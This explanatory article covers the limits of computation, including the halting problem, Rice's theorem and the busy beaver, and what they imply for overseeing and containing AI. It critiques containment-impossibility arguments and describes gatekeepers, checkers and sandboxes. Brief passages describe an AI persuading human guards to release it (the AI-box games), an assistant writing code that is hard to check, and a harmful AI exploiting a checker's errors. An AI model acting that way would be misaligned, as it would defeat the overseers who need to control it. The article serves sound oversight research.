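# Formal limits on an AI predicting itself or its equals, and what they imply for oversight

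## What the limits are about, and the argument most of them share

Several theorems of logic and computer science together establish that no system can perfectly predict itself, an equal, or every possible program. The oldest date from the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, and they concern computation in general. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied them to three practical questions: whether a superhuman AI, one that outperforms people at most intellectual work, can predict what people will do; whether people can oversee such an AI; and whether an AI can safely build its own successor. Some writers hold that the theorems rule out one or another of these entirely.

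In each case one system, the predictor, makes a statement about the behaviour of a target system, which may be the predictor itself, as when a program forecasts its own next step. An overseer is the person or system that must judge whether an AI's conduct or output is acceptable. Only some of these judgments require predictions.

### Programs and undecidable questions

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step. To prove something about all programs, mathematicians replace real computers with the Turing machine, a simplified model that Alan Turing introduced in his 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head.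 The tape can be any length, and the machine can run for any number of steps. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

A program's text is a string of symbols, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input. A universal machine takes the text of any program and runs it.

A yes-or-no question that covers infinitely many cases, such as "is this number prime?", is decidable if a single program answers every case correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no program does. These terms apply to the whole set of cases, not to any single case. For a single case, there is always a program that gives the correct answer, either one that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no". Even if nobody knows which of the two is correct, that doesn't make the case undecidable.

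### The diagonal argument

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program answers the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it may stop the next day or never.

Suppose someone had written a perfect predictor, `halts(p, x)`, which always returns true if program `p` stops on input `x` and false if it does not. Then anyone could write this:

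```
define contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of some program, uses the predictor `halts` to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and stops at once if `halts` returns false. The prediction is wrong in both cases. Since the argument assumed only that a perfect `halts` exists, no such predictor can exist.

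Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the halting problem nor the self-referential argument in his 1936 paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given machine will keep writing digits forever. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because the definitions and the universal machine are in his paper. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says the proof formalises an old argument about "why you can never have perfect introspection". In that argument, anyone who could foresee what they would do in ten seconds could then do something else.

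The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row and a column for every program, where each cell records whether the row's program stops on the text of the column's program. The program `contrary` reverses every cell on the diagonal, so its behaviour differs from each row in at least one place. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives the general form, following 1969 work by the mathematician F. William Lawvere. Let f(s, t) be the value that t assigns to s, let α be a function that changes values, and let g(t) = α(f(t, t)). If some t₀ in the table described g, then f(t₀, t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)), so α would leave that value unchanged. Negation changes both true and false, so when α is negation, no t₀ describes g.

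Yanofsky obtains Cantor's theorem on infinite sets, Russell's paradox and Gödel's incompleteness theorem from the same scheme, and concludes that they are limitations rather than paradoxes. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) treats the halting problem the same way. The physicist David Wolpert used a related argument about "inference devices", which model anything that observes, predicts or remembers.

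The argument works only if the target can apply the predictor to itself and the target's reaction would make every possible prediction false. It does not apply to a shopper who hears "you will buy an umbrella" and then buys one. That prediction is a fixed point, meaning it stays true after the target has reacted to it.

### Rice's theorem and Kolmogorov complexity

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the halting result to other properties of what programs compute. Rice's theorem states that every such property is undecidable over the class of all programs if it is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it.

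The usual proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution of the halting problem. Take the property "prints the word hello at some point", and suppose a perfect checker for it existed. To find out whether program `p` stops on input `x`, write a new program that first runs `p` on `x` without printing anything and then prints hello. The new program prints hello exactly if `p` stops on `x`. The checker's verdict on it would therefore answer the halting question, which no program can do in general. For another property, replace the final step with a program that has the property. (If a program that computes nothing already has it, use the opposite property instead.)

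Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that it is decidable whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but argues that safety is undecidable because it concerns what a system does. Rice read the result strongly, as showing that no general method can extract any information about what an arbitrary program computes, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

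A related limit concerns description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, write it as

C(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is the machine that runs the programs and |p| is the length of program p in bits. They take U to be "optimal", which means that no other programming language gives descriptions shorter by more than a constant. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million: there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

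No program computes the complexity C of every string. If one did, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number N. This second program needs about log₂ N bits to store N, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. For large N, the total is far less than N bits. Yet the program would print a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds on complexity are still easy to get, because the length of any program that prints a string is one, but no general method can determine whether a shorter program exists.

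### Four tasks that popular accounts run together

An observer could try to predict every action a system will take, which is the most demanding task, or only one property of its behaviour, such as whether it will ever send an email. The observer could also check an output the system has already produced, or limit what the system can affect by restricting its access, running time or tools, regardless of what it would do with them.

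In simple cases, we can do one of these without another. A club player cannot predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict who will win. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that people cannot predict a superintelligence, but it also quotes a remark on the balance between "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Multiplying two numbers confirms whether they are factors of a third, however they were found. (If the output is itself a program, and the question is what it will do on every input, checking it again requires predicting a property.) A wrapper can limit any program by running it for a million steps and then cutting it off. The wrapper's author knows it will always stop without predicting anything about the program inside.

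Arguments from the theorems often switch from one task to another. Haider defines complete control of an AI as being able to fully predict its actions and having it meet every safety requirement, then cites the halting problem as one reason containment is impossible. Containing an AI with a wrapper or a locked door requires far less than full predictability. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more careful claim that aligning an AI with human values requires predicting some aspects of its behaviour. It doesn't specify which aspects, or whether a designer could secure them by construction. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, groups the verification of mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents under "unverifiability". But computers check finite formal proofs every day, and the remaining doubt is about whether the checker is correct.

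*The Hard Problem of Hard Alignment*, an essay for general readers, imagines an oracle that reports whether a language model can ever advocate violence. The essay constructs a model that advocates violence if and only if a given Turing machine halts, and correctly concludes that no oracle can be right about every model. It then calls it "a mathematical fact" that preventing a model from producing such sentences is impossible. The proof doesn't show this, because a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" never advocates violence in its output, and we can verify that without an oracle. The essay does warn against a "glib reading" of Rice's theorem that would lead to despair.

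ScienceBlog's account of a paper by Zenil and colleagues makes a similar jump. It goes from the difficulty of predicting an AI agent's behaviour to the conclusion that alignment may be unachievable even in principle. It describes the proof as reducing prediction to the halting problem, but a reduction in that direction would show only that prediction is no harder than halting. Showing that prediction is at least as hard requires reducing the halting problem to prediction. The best-known argument of this kind claims that no one can contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of that argument back to Rice.

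### Four questions to put to an impossibility theorem

Which class of targets does the theorem cover? The halting theorem covers all programs, and the order of its quantifiers matters. It establishes that for every method there is a program on which the method fails. It does not establish that there is a program on which every method fails. With M for methods and p for programs:

- proved: ∀M ∃p (M fails on p)
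- false: ∃p ∀M (M fails on p)

The second statement is false because, for any given program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is correct. Even `contrary` defeats only the predictor inside it. An outsider who sees that predictor return `false` knows that `contrary` will stop.

Some programs are easy to predict despite the theorems. A reply to the forum question *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* gives the example of a program that consists of "return 0". Other short programs are hard to predict. Suppose a program tests the even numbers in turn, starting from 4, and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so predicting whether it halts means settling the conjecture. Some restricted classes of programs are decidable, including Turing machines with two letters and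 two states, according to *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015). In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI is undecidable, but point out that designers can still construct AIs from an enumerable set with proofs of alignment. The LessWrong post *Design, Implement and Verify* objects that the argument from Rice's theorem to undecidable friendliness "proves too much", since it applies equally to the property "adds 2 numbers".

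The 2026 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI) infers from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". But Rice's theorem is about classes of programs, and it doesn't apply to whether one finished system is safe on every input, which is a single question with a single answer. Undecidability can still arise for one system when the question is what it does on each possible input. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the halting problem for one fixed universal machine is as hard as the halting problem for all machines. Similarly, if an AI will run any program that users give it, a method for predicting what it does on any given input would have to work for all programs.

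The undecidability theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee, which is a promise of correctness on every case, including cases built to defeat the predictor. The theorem does not apply to a tool that may answer "unknown", though the tool's usefulness then depends on how often it gives that answer. The essay *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011) describes how its author once saw unsolvability as "an insurmountable wall" and was surprised by an article on tools that prove termination in practice.

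How often a predictor must fail depends on how one counts programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for one common type of Turing machine, a fast method correctly decides whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs grow. The method works because the tape has a left end, and the head of a typical random program falls off it before the program has done anything interesting. The proof fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions. Bienvenu and colleagues showed that on optimal machines, for every method, the share of programs up to a given length on which it errs or gives no answer stays above some positive number as the length grows. Both results count every string of code equally, although programmers do not write random strings.

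Measurements on real code are more informative here. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software verification contest and asked whether each stops on all inputs. A model lost 32 points for wrongly declaring that a program always stops and gained 2 for correctly declaring it. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have placed second and third among the contest's specialised tools when they answered only if ten attempts agreed. In single attempts, GPT-5 reached an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.98 on programs that stop and 0.97 on those that may not. But it supplied a valid certificate (finite evidence that a machine could check) in only 41% of the cases where it correctly identified a program that can run forever. The models also did worse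 on longer programs. The contest includes only programs with known answers, so the sample leaves out those that nobody has been able to settle.

A target can set out to do the opposite of a forecast only if it can receive the forecast or work it out. In the halting proof, the target contains a copy of the predictor and uses it to compute the forecast. A target that can do neither may still be hard to predict, because data are lacking or its behaviour is chaotic, but that difficulty needs separate evidence.

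The proof that halting is undecidable assumes unlimited time and memory, but real computers have finite memory. A deterministic program with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ configurations, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated one and will never stop. Halting is therefore decidable for such programs in principle, though even 300 bits allow more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

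A version of the diagonal argument also applies when time is limited. The question is then whether a program, run on its own text, stops within t steps. Running it for t steps gives the answer. If some predictor always answered much sooner, `contrary` could call it and still have time to do the opposite, so a correct predictor must sometimes take about t steps. This limits a predictor that is no faster than its target, including an exact copy. A predictor with far more time can run the target to the end and see what it does, provided it has the target's exact program and inputs, which nobody has for a human being.

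## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from the halting problem. It argues that nobody can reliably stop a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, from doing harm, because that would require solving the halting problem. A revised version appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, and the press reported on it.

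Both versions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of control methods. Some restrict what a machine can do, for example by isolating it or by shutting it down when it trips an alarm. Others try to give it acceptable goals. Complete isolation would lose the benefits of the machine, so Alfonseca and colleagues consider a controller that lets the machine act whenever its actions are harmless and stops it whenever they are not.

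### From a halting program to a harmful one

Let R be a program and D its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. The function Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D would harm humans, and false otherwise. The function Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise. The argument assumes a precise definition of harm, so the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm.

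The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any Turing machine T and any input I:

```
define HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

T has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. A perfect Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem.

This proof is valid. It is the usual proof of Rice's theorem, with causing harm in place of printing hello. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with the step from halting to harm and applies it to programs that must never open a safe.

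Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R in isolation. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, treats this claim as central to the proof, but the proof doesn't need it, and it isn't true in general. If a program contains no harmful operation and has no way to create or call one, we can tell that it is safe by reading its text, without running it.

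### From all programs to one machine

The theorem covers all pairs of programs and inputs, and most of those programs are not useful, let alone superintelligent. Applying the theorem to a superintelligence requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything such a machine can run, and that its programming language has at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

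The conclusion depends on this assumption, but the assumption is too weak to support it for any single machine. The ability to simulate every program does not imply that every simulated program can cause real harm. Python, for example, has a command for deleting files, but someone could write a Python program that simulates any Turing machine on request, prints the result and never uses that command. If we replace harm with file deletion, this program meets all three conditions, yet we know that it will never delete a file. For the question to be undecidable for one fixed machine, the machine would also have to act on what it simulates, for instance by carrying out any program it is given, including HaltHarm.

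The conclusion does hold for superintelligent programs as a class, provided that at least one safe superintelligence, R₀, is possible. For any program T and input I, a programmer could write a program that behaves like R₀ while running T on I in the background, and that turns harmful if and only if T stops. This program would be about as capable as R₀. Therefore, no method can sort all superintelligent programs into safe and harmful ones. A developer could still build R₀ itself and perhaps prove that it is safe.

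The result also depends on the definition of Control, which must allow a run if and only if the run is harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a controller that blocks every program not proved safe. If the proofs are sound, such a controller lets no harmful program through, but it also blocks many harmless ones, which may be a serious drawback. The argument in the 2021 version starts by assuming that people have contained the machine perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to let it out. It then proves that the decision to release is undecidable over all programs.

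Compared with the preprint, the revised version adds a concession after the main result. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people accept approximate solutions to other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code. At best, they write, we would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. They also observe that we run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident in them for practical purposes. On whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, they write that "computability theory cannot answer this question", which is a far more modest claim than the title.

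### Designing a system that does not run arbitrary programs

CSER replied in February 2021 that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER recognised that Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to address this objection by assuming that a superintelligence might run any program as a subroutine. It answered that engineers could build the AI not to do so, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary either.

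Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. Superintelligent machines, they say, would use Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation, and would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors. The first point is weak because most verified software is already written in Turing-complete languages, and engineers restrict the programs they write in them. The second is stronger, since an action's consequences depend on facts that appear nowhere in the program's text. However, that difficulty is a lack of knowledge about the world and is unrelated to the halting problem.

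CSER's proposal has become harder to apply now that AI systems write and run programs. Pérez-Acle describes an assistant that submits code to a gatekeeper, which must decide whether each program may run. The assistant's designers do not choose these programs, and a misbehaving assistant could write ones that are hard to check. The designers can still limit which files the code can reach, which operations it can use and how long it can run.

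CSER's reply does not refute the theorem about all programs, but shows that the theorem doesn't imply the same result for any particular design. The reply does not establish that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence with a proof of safety. CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee in practice, and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

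### Traits that depend on how a machine works

Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that we may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem applies only to what Fox calls semantic traits, which depend only on which outputs a machine gives for which inputs. Fox calls all other traits, such as how fast a machine runs, syntactic.

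Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers might have been just as good, but people would have thought it less intelligent. Fox makes a similar argument about containment, which as defined here includes preventing leaks of dangerous information. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then print something harmless. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, even though the final output would match that of a machine that never wrote the secret.

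Fox agrees with Alfonseca and colleagues on the main point, that containment is semantic and therefore undecidable if it means only that a machine's outputs do not harm humans. Fox considers the question open for the wider definition, but expects that it may be undecidable too.

That expectation is probably right, because a trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of states and stops on every input". The HaltHarm argument also works without Rice's theorem. A program that simulates T and then prints a secret, instead of doing harm, leaks the secret if T stops. If the simulation itself reveals nothing secret, the program is contained in Fox's wider sense exactly when T never stops. Fox has found a real gap in the argument about recognising superintelligence, but this gives overseers no new way to check a machine.

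### Whether guaranteed halting makes safety easier to establish

Melo and colleagues propose building AIs that always halt. Many neural networks already do, because a standard network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations for each input and then stops. A language model generating text piece by piece might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. But halting is no longer guaranteed when someone runs the model in an outer loop as an agent. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a global step counter, or with an internal parameter that eventually forces the system into one of a few final states. They suggest about 32 such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

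They argue that once a system is sure to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable. This is true for a single input, because an overseer can run the system to the end in isolation and judge the output. It isn't true for all inputs if these can be of any length. Take any Turing machine T with its input, and consider this program:

```
define patient(n):
    run T for n steps
    if T has stopped:
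        HarmHumans()
    stop
```

The program halts for every number n, and it does harm for some n if and only if T eventually halts. A method that could decide safety for all programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem.

In the paper's own example, alignment is decidable because the system is guaranteed to halt and every input has the same fixed length. With L bits there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so an overseer could in principle try them all. But forty characters of text at eight bits each already allow 2³²⁰ inputs, or about 10⁹⁶, and Melo and colleagues themselves call this approach intractable. They also say that halting does not guarantee alignment. Guaranteed halting alone therefore does not make safety decidable, and adding fixed-length inputs makes it decidable only by a search too large for anyone to carry out.

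*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends the claim that a general method is impossible to the class of all finite hardware configurations. Each configuration is finite, but the class contains infinitely many, so the result is again about a class and not about one machine of a known size.

Guaranteed halting is more useful for another part of the proposal, a judge program that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with an approved default. The judge needs the model to finish so that there is an output to examine, but it doesn't have to predict what the model will do. The judge's guarantee is only as good as its definition of "acceptable", and Melo and colleagues regard writing that definition as the main difficulty. They also warn that a judge designed for single outputs gives no assurance about an agent that produces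 many outputs in a loop.

### The five-state busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be by asking how one could stop a program from being a "busy beaver". Among the Turing machines with n states and two symbols that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most non-blank symbols on the tape. A related quantity, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and, if it was still running, know that it would never stop.

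Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in both versions of their paper that busy beavers were known only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine known, found in 1989, left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others seemed to run forever, and nobody had proved that they did. They thought it reasonable to assume that determining whether a superintelligence could harm humans would be even harder.

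*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof, released in spring 2024, that the 1989 five-state champion wins on both counts. The proof came from an online collaboration that began in 2022, and most of the contributors had no academic position. Allen Brady, who published the proof for four states in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state values.

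The collaboration had to determine whether each relevant machine stops. There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines, but the proof generates them in a tree and leaves out redundant ones, which reduces the number to 181,385,789. It then applies a series of "deciders", programs that each settle the question for one family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes every configuration the machine will reach, has no way out, and contains none in which the machine stops. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both the list of machines and the result for each. The code is public,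 so anyone can rerun the check.

So people can settle every case of a given size even though no single method works for all sizes. This is consistent with the 2021 version of the paper, which notes that the problem may be decidable for a given n and that the algorithms must become more complex without limit as n grows. But the paper's example of an unsettled case no longer supports its pessimism.

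The example offers only limited encouragement, however. The proof came 35 years after the champion was found, and some six-state machines already pose problems that Blanchard and colleagues believe to be mathematically hard. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove the value of S for 748 states.

Safety engineers have an advantage over the busy beaver researchers, who had to deal with every machine of a given size, however strange. A developer needs only one design that works and can reject any that is too hard to analyze. But developers have less of this freedom when a system's inner workings come from training rather than being written by hand.

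### What the press made of the theorems

According to CSER, many popular accounts in early 2021 presented the paper as showing that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. The paper does argue that total containment is impossible in principle, so its title and abstract are partly responsible for the misreading, but these accounts extended the claim to complex AI in general.

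*Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), published by a Ukrainian technology site in September 2026, reports that the halting problem refutes the technological singularity. It credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which cites the science site Futura. The only research it describes is Turing's 1936 paper and Rice's theorem, which it dates to 1951. Its conclusion depends on defining the singularity as the point at which machines can solve every problem. The halting problem does rule that out, but it does not prevent machines from becoming much better than people at science or engineering, since people have no general method for solving the halting problem either.

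A Russian-language story from October 2026, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"), attributes its claim to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gives no authors, title or date for it. The study is probably Rice's 1953 paper in that journal, because the story relies on Rice's theorem and gives the same year. If so, the study was 73 years old and predates the term "artificial intelligence". Parts of the story must come from another source, since it also discusses a quantum algorithm from 1996.

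The same story infers from Rice's theorem that nobody can prove that an AI will always behave safely. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so a proof about one particular AI may still be possible. The story also argues that some problems take too long to solve. Its main example is finding the shortest route through 20 cities, which it says would take an ordinary computer 77 years. That figure assumes the computer tries every route. A textbook method from the 1960s takes only seconds. To show that safety testing requires enormous computing power, the story cites six settings with ten options each. That makes a million combinations, which is not many for a computer if each test is quick.

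Advocates of AI safety make similar mistakes. *The verification gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice, and Melo and colleagues, to support the claim that "absolute control and universal verification" of general-purpose AI are impossible. The part about universal verification is correct if it means that no single method can verify every system. But Melo and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson for design: developers should build AIs that come with proofs.

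### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people will not be able to control a superintelligence. In one of his arguments, as Haider summarises it, an AI is given the order "Disobey this order". It disobeys if it obeys and obeys if it disobeys, so no AI can follow every command. This is true but gives little support to his conclusion, because an overseer needs certain commands, such as "stop", to work every time and does not need every possible command to work. A lift cannot carry out the instruction "do not carry out this instruction" either, but its emergency stop still works.

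Yampolskiy's broader case is better because it combines several difficulties. Direct commands cannot cover every situation. We could give the AI values to guide it where commands run out, but people do not agree on a moral code, and nobody knows how to write one down completely. Verification can then at best make safety probable. That leaves confinement, and Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its box. But the box has human guards, and a clever AI can talk to them. Fox cites five experiments from 2002 in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a gatekeeper, through text alone, to release it. He succeeded three times. Five games between people are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they suggest that the decision to release one should not rest with a single person who talks to it.

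The argument is most persuasive when it concerns accumulated risk. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful action in every million actions it reviews, and that these errors are independent. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one error could be catastrophic and irreversible, the "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate described by Alfonseca and colleagues is reassuring only if it is actually tiny. The independence assumption may also be too optimistic, because a capable AI that wanted to cause harm would look for the checker's mistakes and exploit them. An overseer facing such an AI would want a worst-case guarantee, and the theorems rule out a general method for providing one.

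This argument is serious, but the theorems support only a small part of it. They set no minimum error rate for a particular AI with a particular checker. If overseers could halve the error rate with each action, the total risk would never exceed twice the first error rate, however long the AI ran. A checker that blocks every action it cannot show to be safe can limit its mistakes to blocking safe actions. To conclude that a superintelligence is uncontrollable, Yampolskiy must also assume that the AI would find weaknesses faster than its overseers could remove them, and that a single failure would be irreversible. Both assumptions are about actual systems and the people who run them, so no result about Turing machines can confirm or refute them.

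## What a checker can and cannot certify about programs

Alfonseca and colleagues asked for a controller that judges every program correctly. A less demanding gatekeeper could require evidence and refuse any program that comes without it. Pérez-Acle worked out what such evidence can establish when an AI assistant submits programs for approval. The gatekeeper in this model has the exact rules, can read the code and can run it for any length of time. Since it lacks no information, anything it still cannot establish is due to the limits of computation.

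The model has three rules, each about what an observer can see a program do:

- Safety: the program never performs one forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same values in the same order, whichever of two secrets it receives.
- Responsiveness: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

A "rulebook" is a system of certificates either for programs that obey a rule or for programs that break it. It covers a program if some certificate for that program passes a fixed test that always finishes. It is sound if it covers only the kind of program it is meant for.

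### Which side of a rule evidence can settle

Violations of the safety rule are easy to certify. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the safe open.

But no sound rulebook can certify every safe program, because such a rulebook would let us solve the halting problem. As in HaltHarm, we can write a program that runs a Turing machine M on an input I and opens the safe if M stops. This program is safe exactly when M never stops. We could then run M on I while searching through all possible certificates for the program's safety. Eventually either M would stop or we would find a certificate, so we would know whether M stops.

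For confidentiality, neither side has a complete rulebook. One program runs M and then publishes its secret, so it is confidential exactly when M never stops. Another publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1 it runs M first and then publishes 0. This program leaks exactly when M never stops. Someone who compares its two runs sees a 0 in one and nothing yet in the other, and can't tell whether the second 0 is still to come. (The rule ignores timing. If a difference in timing counted as a leak, watching would be enough to confirm one.)

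No error-free checker can confirm every program that answers all its inputs, or detect every program that doesn't. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and answers 0 otherwise. It answers every input exactly when M never stops. A second program, which runs M to the end before answering anything, fails to answer exactly when M never stops. A checker that could do either task could therefore confirm that M never stops whenever that is true, which is impossible in general.

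Pérez-Acle also proved that a rule about visible behaviour has complete certificates exactly when two conditions hold. A finite record of behaviour must be enough to show that a program follows the rule, whatever it does later, and it must be possible to write a second program that lists all such records. "Calls the audit function on input 0" meets both conditions, but "never opens the safe" fails the first because the program could still open the safe after the record ends. When either kind of rule would serve, it is better to require a visible action than to forbid one.

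### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can be turned into a test for the gatekeeper:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        open_safe()
```

The code is short and easy to read, and it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample. When Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, it passed the test every time. A similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed the test at step 1,001.

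Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program unless someone proves the conjecture. This is not strictly true, because a rulebook that lists the program as allowed is sound if the conjecture is true. But an overseer needs to know that the rulebook is sound, and nobody could know that without a proof.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle the matter for this program, and AI has come closer to one. In September, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* ("GPT-6 Astra makes a major breakthrough on Goldbach's conjecture") that OpenAI's model had proved a weaker statement, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Such numbers need not be prime. For example, 8 has three prime factors (2 × 2 × 2). The proof therefore certifies that a program searching for exceptions to the weaker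 statement will never find one, but it doesn't certify the original program. Even a full proof of Goldbach's conjecture would not change the general theorem, because other programs depend on other open problems.

### What a time limit changes

Suppose the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within T steps. The gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where opening the safe has no effect. As with halting within a time limit, the diagonal argument shows that a checker that reads the code cannot be both always correct and much faster:

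```
define defy(T):
    if checker(defy, T) == "permitted":
        open_safe()
    stop
```

An always-correct checker must spend T steps on `defy`, up to a constant factor. The program is tiny because it stores T only as a number, so a few hundred characters of code can require a billion steps of checking. In the worst case, an always-correct check of the code takes about as many steps as running the program in the sandbox. Faster checkers exist, but each must sometimes abstain or make a mistake.

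Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every budget about the program written to defeat them. They included one that ran the program for half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

The same argument applies to machines with finite memory. Safety, like halting, is decidable for programs with m bits of memory. But a checker that is always correct on such programs needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them, and if its own code is short, it also needs at least roughly m bits of memory.

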